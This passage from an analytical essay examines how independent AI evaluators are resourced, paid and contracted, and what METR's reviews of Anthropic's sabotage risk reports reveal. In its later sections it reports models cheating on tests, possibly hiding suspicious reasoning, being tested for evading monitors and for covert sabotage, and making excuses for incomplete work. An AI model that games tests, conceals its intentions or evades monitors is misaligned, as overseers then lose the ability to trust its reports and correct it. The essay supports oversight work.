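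Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several AI companies to recognise recurring problems and spread good safety practices between them. An evaluator who has watched ten models cheat on tests will probably recognise cheating by the eleventh more quickly. That advantage depends on having seen some failures. An evaluator whose first ten models all behaved perfectly has only practised approving models, not finding defects, which is a good reason to train evaluators on models with known faults.

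### How much time do AI evaluators have?

A January 2026 estimate put the number of specialist staff evaluating advanced AI at a few hundred worldwide. If there are 300, they can work a total of 480,000 hours a year. At an assumed $250 an hour, the price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited (AAL-1) audit would buy 1,200 to 2,400 hours. These 300 specialists could therefore complete 200 to 400 such audits a year, or at most 120 moderate (AAL-2) ones.

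That is much less in practice than it sounds, even for a handful of leading developers, because the same people also invent the tests, do research and advise governments, and developers trust only a few organisations with unreleased models. Demand is also uneven, and two companies releasing new models in the same month may want the same six people.

Testing time often limits evaluators more than staff numbers do. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. A team of six can work about 550 hours in that time, less than half the hours needed for the smallest audit in the calculation above. Adding people helps only partly, because somebody has to discover an odd behaviour before anyone can design a test to explain it. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can strongly influence the timing and scope of assessments that rely on confidential information,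 so a short window may be the developer's choice rather than a sign of the evaluator's carelessness.

Longer placements inside a company ease the time pressure on evaluators but give them much more to read. By October 2026, six METR researchers had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and predicted that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the one at large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Other security specialists in the same article welcomed the access and did not raise this objection.

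Six people working full time have 9,600 hours a year, enough for four to eight limited audits under the assumptions above. That is ample time for a report on one model or one safety claim, but Krell is right that it is far too little for a verdict on everything the company does. How much the six can credibly sign depends on how narrowly they define the question. A reader should look for a list of what they examined and, more importantly, what they didn't have time to examine.

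Besides automation, Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors form consortia or subcontract work outside their expertise, so that the available staff can do more audits. They also list rapid growth in the number of auditors "without compromising quality" among the most urgent challenges. New auditors need training from the experienced people who are already writing the reports. If the law suddenly creates demand for audits before new auditors are trained, signers' workloads could jump in a way that the studies of established audit partners don't cover.

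The risk of fatigue from signing many reports is probably greatest at the cheaper end of the market, where one firm may certify hundreds of ordinary AI products against the same checklist. Such a firm could publish the number of reports it issues, the number of staff who worked on them and the median hours spent per report, with separate figures for the testers and the signer. Readers could then see how much time the signer typically had to review a report and disagree with it, and no client's secrets would be revealed.

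## How does payment by the assessed company affect findings?

A signer with plenty of time can still have a financial reason to leave a defect out of her report. In most audit markets, the assessed company chooses and pays the signer, and it wants a favourable report to show customers, investors and regulators. She knows the company can hire someone else next year, so it doesn't have to threaten or bribe her.

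### When honesty costs more than concealment

In an invented example, a signer makes $100,000 in profit each year from assessing one developer and expects to keep the client for another five years, so the developer's future business is worth $500,000 to her. She then finds a serious defect. Reporting it would raise the chance that the developer leaves by 40 percentage points, which would cost her $200,000 on average. If she conceals it, there is a 2% chance that she is found out and loses $5 million to fines, lawsuits and departing clients. Concealment would therefore cost her $100,000 on average, half as much as reporting the defect.

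Concealment pays whenever

increase in the chance of losing the client × value of its future business > chance of discovery × cost of discovery

| Situation | Expected cost of reporting the defect | Expected cost of concealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| The client brings four times as much business | $800,000 | $100,000 |
| The penalty arrives ten years later (discounted at 10% a year) | $200,000 | $39,000 |
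| Somebody back-checks 20% of reports and always finds the defect | $200,000 | $1,080,000 |
| A regulator assigns signers, so the client can't leave | $0 | $100,000 |

Few signers would make this calculation deliberately. A signer may find the client's explanation a little more convincing than it deserves, or decide that a doubtful result isn't worth another week of testing.

Payment can distort findings even when every signer is honest. Signers differ in strictness, and companies with something to hide will tend to choose the lenient ones, who then get more work without having changed their minds about anything. A company can also shop around. If it commissions three strict signers who each report 80% of defects, and publishes only the most favourable report, a defective model has a 49% chance of passing at least one of them. With three lenient signers, who each report half of all defects,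 the chance is 87.5%. (Both figures assume that the signers' mistakes are independent. Signers who use similar tests would offer the company less choice.)

Clients do leave after adverse findings, as X left FTI, although the timing alone doesn't prove why.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

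Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, despite rules that looked strict. Plants said they paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

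The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, by measuring the same pollutants in the same places.
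- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of the plants outside the reform. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

| Readings | Ordinary system: auditor | Ordinary system: back-check | Reform: auditor | Reform: back-check |
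|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in chimney smoke, between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants, within the legal limit | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the ordinary system, and about 5% under the reform. If the back-checks are accurate, auditors under the ordinary system reported at most 35% of the violations, while those under the reform may have reported as many as 86%.

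The false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The back-checks showed no such cluster, so it didn't come from plants cutting pollution only as far as the law required. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no obvious reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, and the researchers suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring. This is a clear case of routine approval, because the reported figure didn't depend on what came out of the chimney.

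Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Reported readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the reformed system, in which the plant neither chose nor paid the auditor. Changing the incentives greatly reduced the bias, at least in Gujarat, although earlier researchers had suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

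The reform also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times. The size of the average improvement is less certain, because it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give good reasons for thinking the readings were genuine.

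### What the experiment can't isolate

The experiment can't show the effect of changing only who paid, because the reformed plants also lost the power to choose or dismiss their auditor, and the auditors received almost twice the usual fee and faced back-checks. Duflo and colleagues argue that these parts depend on one another. If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. With back-checks alone, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Without any checks, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

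Some evidence bears on individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But every auditor in the reform became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors also seemed to report more accurately at ordinary plants after a recent back-check, though the researchers treat this as tentative evidence. The experiment therefore supports changing the whole arrangement more strongly than it supports only banning payment by the client.

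The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. It would be harder to copy for AI because two teams may disagree about what counts as dangerous behaviour in a model, whereas two teams with the right equipment can measure the same chimney ten days apart. The Gujarat market, with many small audit firms competing on price, looks more like the future market for certifying ordinary AI products than like METR's work on a few advanced models.

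### Bond ratings and car inspections

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Rating agencies used to charge investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P made the change, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

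Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. The rise occurred only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. It saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

However, higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change and finds that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default. It attributes this to the better private information that agencies got through their contracts with issuers. Both findings can hold, because issuer payment may have increased both the agencies' ability to tell good bonds from bad (d' in signal detection theory) and their leaning towards favourable verdicts (c). The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found among individual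 bonds suggests pressure, but it could also reflect better information, since the issuers with the most to gain also had the most reason to share good news. AI developers can make a similar case for paying evaluators directly, because an evaluator under contract may see material that an outsider can't.

By the 2008 financial crisis, the pressure was much more open. Banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recounts that if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor.

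Customers also shop for lenient assessors when each fee is tiny. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle-emission tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle they failed. The findings are correlational, but customers who shop for leniency would be expected to leave after a failed test. The researchers argue that competition encourages this kind of misconduct especially when facilities can't compete freely on price, since leniency is then one of the few things they can offer.

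Vehicle inspectors' results also cluster at the legal limit, as inspectors' results did in Gujarat. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found a sharp drop in the number of emission results at the threshold. When the state tightened its standards, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

### The argument from reputation

Studies of financial auditing are more reassuring. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined American companies in financial distress. Auditors who earned more from a company, for the audit or for other services, were no less likely to warn that it might not survive. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that local offices of the largest audit firms didn't treat their biggest clients more favourably.

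The usual explanation is reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, summarises the argument that no single fee is worth risking the investor trust on which an agency's business depends. In the example at the start of this section, discovery would then cost a signer with hundreds of other clients far more than $5 million. However, the same study notes that several papers have found that the payment model affects ratings.

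Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say audit research shows that financial ties systematically bias findings towards management. That is too sweeping, because some studies found no effect. But every company in those studies chose and paid its auditor. The studies compare large fees with small ones, so they can't show what would happen if somebody else chose and paid the auditor.

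Clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, after Enron's fraud came to light, so reputation does have commercial value. But the threat of losing it had not prevented the failure. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000.

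Reputation can encourage accuracy even in a weak market. Duflo and colleagues cite their own related research, which found some evidence that Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But this works only if clients or their customers eventually learn who was accurate. In AI evaluation they rarely can, so carelessness is less likely to damage an evaluator's reputation.

### When access works like a fee

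Even an evaluator who charges nothing can lose access by criticising a developer, because testing unreleased models, reading internal records and interviewing staff all require the developer's permission. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She asked what they were leaving unsaid as a result. Her account is second-hand and the evaluators are anonymous, but it fits what METR's Rif Saurous told the state Senate about "soft pressure".

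The expected-value comparison also applies here, with future access in place of future fees. Access may be the stronger incentive, because only a few developers make the most capable models, whereas a security auditor who loses one client can look for another among thousands of companies. An evaluator barred by one of these developers can still test its public products, but too late to influence their release.

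Access can also depend on whether a developer's staff feel free to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may learn less from interviews even when the developer formally grants them.

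As a partial remedy, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have called in an open letter for developers to give several evaluation groups the same access that their own safety employees have. A developer that punished one critical evaluator would then still face scrutiny from the others, although it could choose a friendlier set of evaluators next time.

### Who pays AI evaluators?

METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, and on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for its evaluations. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

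METR's donors have become much more generous. METR told them in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each main line of work could use about $5 million in 2026. CNBC reported that by August 2026 METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because commitments aren't yet income. With that much money, METR shouldn't need a developer's fees to pay its staff, but it still needs developers' models. Its fundraising probably also benefits from the privileged access that makes its reports unusual, so losing access could indirectly cost it money.

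Refusing company money removes one motive for bias but doesn't guarantee neutrality, because donors can have preferences too. A donor who fears AI may welcome alarming results, and one who owns shares in a developer may not. Readers should therefore know who the largest donors are.

Commercial evaluators are growing as well. Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how well models perform tasks in particular industries. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to about 30 during 2026, and it announced a $40 million funding round in August. This growth doesn't show that its results are biased, but its investors will expect revenue. It matters whether that revenue comes from the developers whose models it measures or from businesses choosing between those models, because the businesses have a reason to want accurate rankings.

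Accenture's position is simpler, because Anthropic is paying it directly. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it was paying because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other non-profits were discussing a similar pilot that they would pay for themselves. If both go ahead, comparing them will be useful but imperfect, because the paid and unpaid evaluators may examine different questions and both will still depend on Anthropic for access.

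An evaluator's staff may have personal interests that don't appear in its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. An employee with $2 million in a developer's shares would lose $40,000 if her report lowered their value by 2%, even if the developer had never paid her employer. She might also hope to work there later. METR's promise to disclose conflicts should cover such shareholdings, but a wish for a future job is hard to record. Rules can help, such as requiring staff to sell their shares before an assessment or to wait before joining a company they have assessed.

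### Other ways to pay

Each alternative changes some of the incentives and leaves others in place.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fee agreed in advance, whatever the findings | The company can't pay more for a favourable report | The company can still hire somebody else next time |
| Voluntary pooled fund that selects and pays the signer | No single company controls the signer's income | Developers can stop contributing, or withhold access |
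| Compulsory levy | Developers can't withdraw their money in protest | Developers can lobby over the rules and still control much of the evidence |
| Insurer requires the assessment | Somebody who would pay for a disaster wants to know the truth | Some risks may be too large or too unfamiliar to insure |
| Regulator assigns the signer | The company can't shop for leniency | A secure signer may do little work unless somebody checks it |

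Agreeing the fee in advance is the easiest change, and California's criteria for verifiers already forbid payment that depends on the result. A pre-agreed fee is a weak safeguard by itself, because the company can still reward a favourable report by renewing the contract. The emission tests suggest that if a rule also set the same price for every signer but let companies choose among them, signers might compete on leniency instead of price.

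Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. Even $10 million would buy at least 16 limited audits at the prices that Brundage and colleagues estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the fund. This is practical, but it gives an association of developers an early say in who assesses its members, so the independence of the people running the fund would matter as much as the source of its money.

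Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that governments should contribute to a pool as well. Public money would make the fund less dependent on the industry, but politicians who want the industry to grow or slow down could put pressure on the fund.

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation limits cosy relationships, but an auditor who must soon leave one client still needs a reputation that will attract the next. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and its auditors still misreported.

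After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An insurer that offers lower premiums to well-assessed companies will lose money if the assessments are worthless. Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI is harder to insure, because one failure could affect the whole world at once, and that insurance-based assessment needs laws making developers liable for harm. A developer that doesn't expect to pay for an accident has little reason to buy insurance.

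Assignment by a regulator most directly addresses companies' shopping for lenient evaluators, and the results from Gujarat make it the best-supported option if combined with back-checks and adequate fees. However, evaluators of advanced AI are scarce and need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need such time to get started. A regulator would also need the legal power to make developers admit the evaluators it chooses.

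### Should verifiers compete for clients?

The main rival proposal, from the non-profit Fathom, keeps competition between verifiers. Fathom has promoted independent verification organisations since June 2025 and helped draft the federal FRONTIER Act. Its proposal resembles an earlier one by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Under Fathom's plan, as Scholl describes it, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private verifiers, which can lose their licences if they fail to ensure those outcomes. Developers that opt in must obtain a certificate from a licensed verifier, and gain some protection from lawsuits. Supporters hope competition will drive verifiers to develop better tests. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, also argued that the arrangement could separate technical facts from political choices.

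Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on the large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. He proposes the licence to prevent this.

Scholl thinks the licence won't be enough. The credit-rating agencies also had government approval, yet the penalties for their inflated ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. Refusing the business would have lost them market share immediately. He expects competing verifiers to enforce the minimum rules as quickly and cheaply as possible. Customers won't necessarily demand more, because neither they nor the developers would bear all the losses from an AI disaster. He also objects that Fathom's verifiers could punish a developer only by cutting off their own income, whereas Hadfield and Clark would let verifiers impose smaller penalties.

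His criticism of competition for clients is persuasive, and the evidence from ratings, emission tests and Gujarat supports it. A licence could still deter leniency if the government checked verifiers' work often and withdrew licences quickly. In the example at the start of this section, a 20% chance of a back-check raised the expected cost of concealment more than tenfold.

Random assignment, a proposed remedy for the rating agencies, need not destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods, although Scholl argues that it would. The Gujarat auditors couldn't compete for plants under the reform, but in the second year the more accurate ones earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate. Verifiers could compete for higher pay or more assignments by finding more real defects, if the government could measure their accuracy as well as the engineering colleges measured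 pollution.

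## What do the contracts and repeat reports of AI evaluators show?

An evaluator may find a serious problem but be unable to tell anyone because her contract lets the developer block or edit the report. Readers would then see a run of favourable reports, even though she exercised independent judgement every time.

Suppose 30% of a signer's draft reports are adverse, and the developer blocks 80% of the adverse drafts and none of the others. Out of 100 drafts, 6 adverse reports and 70 favourable ones are published, so only about 8% of the published reports are adverse. A much more lenient signer whose reports were never blocked could have the same public record.

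A right to announce redactions removes some of this ambiguity. If the signer may say that the developer removed something important to her conclusion, readers can treat her silence as evidence that it didn't, which they couldn't do if she had no such right.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

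*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes three tiers of evaluator that Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly.

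METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR has publication rights similar to those of second-tier evaluators. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

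Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people at METR who can check the team's reasoning.

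Evaluators had to negotiate for these rights. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI says in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

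Apollo has published its terms, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The table compares Apollo's terms with Anthropic's tiers.

| Arrangement | Access | Permission to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Enough for a narrow investigation | Evaluator needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can refuse to approve the report |
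| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed | Evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's, with three exclusions | No approval needed | Narrow categories; METR can challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, records and staff | Two reports, with a restriction on what staff say | OpenAI can request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain their effect |

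Apollo can't publish information from interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken and a formal attestation makes the company answerable for the statement. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of evidence that may exist only in its employees' memories. Readers of Apollo's reports should therefore check how many attestations OpenAI refused and which conclusions those refusals affect.

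The agreements also differ in who chooses the questions. Apollo's team of six has four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

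Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. A favourable statement from Goodfire would therefore be weaker evidence of independent judgement than one from Apollo, even if Goodfire's researchers do excellent work.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement doesn't meet the pledge Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI instead presented the arrangement as fulfilling the less demanding White House accord. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

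### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, gives readers something to compare these contracts with. It asks for five things:

- Evaluators should keep full editorial control. They should not belong to a developer, do other significant business with it or accept payment that depends on their findings.
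- Developers should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's employees.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. The developer's redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
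- Evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's first tier gives the signer too little editorial control, since a signer who needs the company's approval can't be sure of publishing an adverse finding. The third tier comes much closer, but the exception for other people's data doesn't cover withholding the architecture. If Accenture's other business with Anthropic is significant, it also conflicts with the first condition.

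Apollo's right to explain redactions meets part of the transparency condition. OpenAI's ban on redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable also helps, but a company could still redact the evidence for that finding as confidential. The letter would allow this too if the evidence contained critical intellectual property, so its conditions don't guarantee that readers can check a conclusion.

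The letter names AEF-1, the forum's voluntary standard, as an example of terms the industry could standardise, and cites early adoption by Transluce, SecureBio and METR. One of its examples is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Each developer received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An evaluator can therefore apparently adopt the standard and still leave a developer considerable control over the published evidence.

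On the day of the letter, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluators' access or reporting. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because a voluntary standard for outside evaluations in general may not specify what an evaluator working inside the company should see.

Some of the letter's signatories work for evaluators, including Transluce and METR, and would benefit from better access and secure funding, although they signed in a personal capacity. The conditions also protect readers, but evaluators are likely to judge developers' terms more strictly than their own.

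### Can employees speak to evaluators?

A good contract is of limited use if employees are afraid to answer evaluators' questions. OpenAI dismissed three employees, and it disagrees with two of them about whether they were dismissed for breaking its rules on sensitive information or for how they had communicated with evaluators.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what the employees disclosed and what the rules allowed. The two accounts may describe the same messages, if the company considered them a leak and the employees considered them part of an evaluation. A contract could prevent this confusion by listing the topics staff may discuss with evaluators without asking permission.

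In its letter, the forum asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects the evaluator and doesn't mention employees who talk to her. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement is more helpful than formal permission, but readers can tell whether it works only if METR reports how many people it spoke to and whether any refused.

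### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic are probably the best public series for judging an AI evaluator, because they record disagreements, revisions and limits on access. Most concern reports in which Anthropic argues that its own models pose little risk. The first three cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe.

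METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Opus 4.6 and has two versions, because Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft. METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue makes one of the claims meaningfully uncertain without changing that conclusion, and a critical issue probably would change it. METR reported no critical issues in the 2025 review or in either version of the 2026 review.

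| | October 2025 | February 2026 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 3 significant, 9 minor | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| METR's own tests | Earlier measurements of the length of task that models can complete; none made for this review | Similar measurements, counts of cheating and preliminary tests of evading monitors | The same |
| Not verified or not assessed | Anthropic's estimates of training compute; only one employee interviewed | Whether Opus 4.6 can evade monitors; whether staff felt pressure to change survey answers | The same |
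| Changes by Anthropic | Corrected a claim about training; resolved many objections to earlier drafts | Revised its report after this review | Revisions removed 2 significant and 6 minor issues |
| Text carried over | First in the series | Structure, definitions and criteria for judging redactions | Nearly everything except the resolved issues |

The 2025 correction is the best evidence in the table that METR was examining the case. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on that reasoning to argue that a model couldn't easily hide bad intentions. But if training penalizes a model for writing something suspicious, the model may learn to leave such thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. METR asked for details, and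 Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR used the new answer to support one of its three remaining significant objections.

METR had less success checking Anthropic's answers independently. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, and Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one when it published the review. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's, though one volunteer's account can't rule out a misleading answer. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of bad model behaviour, and dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers. METR said the collection didn't match what the monitors were looking for. That is a sensible reason if true, but readers can't check it.

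In the 2026 reviews, METR relied more on its own findings. While measuring the models' abilities, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison wasn't rigorous because it had used different software and different methods for detecting cheating. The result still gave METR a reason to doubt that Anthropic's alignment tests had caught every serious problem.

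METR also looked closely at evidence that favoured Anthropic. The company had reported that none of 16 surveyed employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had originally given a more positive answer about the model's ability and changed it after a follow-up, which METR pointed out may have put pressure on them. In another case, Anthropic told METR privately that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, a conclusion a routine approver would have had no reason to draw.

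### What changed between February and March?

Most of METR's March review repeats its February review word for word. The repetition is reasonable because METR was reviewing a revised version of the same report and listed every objection it had dropped since February. METR's main conclusion, that the risk was "very low but not negligible", also stayed the same.

An objection can disappear from a repeat report, perhaps because the company no longer makes the disputed claim, while the behaviour behind it remains. Before the revision, METR had objected to Anthropic's claim that models' misconduct never seemed to involve actively hiding it from a monitor that could read their reasoning. METR had noticed Opus 4.6 making excuses for incomplete work, for example by calling a problem "expected". In March, METR dropped the objection but kept the observation in an appendix. A reader who counts only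 the remaining issues would mistake the dropped objection for an improvement in the model.

METR received the revised report on 3 March and sent Anthropic its updated review the next day. A day would be far too short for a new assessment, but it may be enough to check revisions that METR had been discussing with Anthropic for weeks. This is another reason to count the two versions as one judgement.

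Some changes rest on evidence that readers can't see. In the February version, METR withdrew three objections because of private correspondence. For two of them, it summarizes Anthropic's reply. For the third, METR reports only that Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR may have been right to accept that explanation, but readers can't judge this from the public record.

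Anthropic had more control over these reviews than it has over METR's embedded team. In 2025 it could review the text for confidential information, and it made no changes. In early 2026 it could veto publication. METR rephrased one minor objection to reveal less about how the models' training differed, and says the removed information wasn't important to any major conclusion. Anthropic published no veto and no objection to the reviews' criticism, so there is no sign that it abused its power. But METR knew about the veto while it was writing, and readers can't tell how that affected the first draft.

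### The reviews of automated research

METR's next two reviews cover a different danger, that AI could automate research and development and make progress too fast to control. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and less capable models did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

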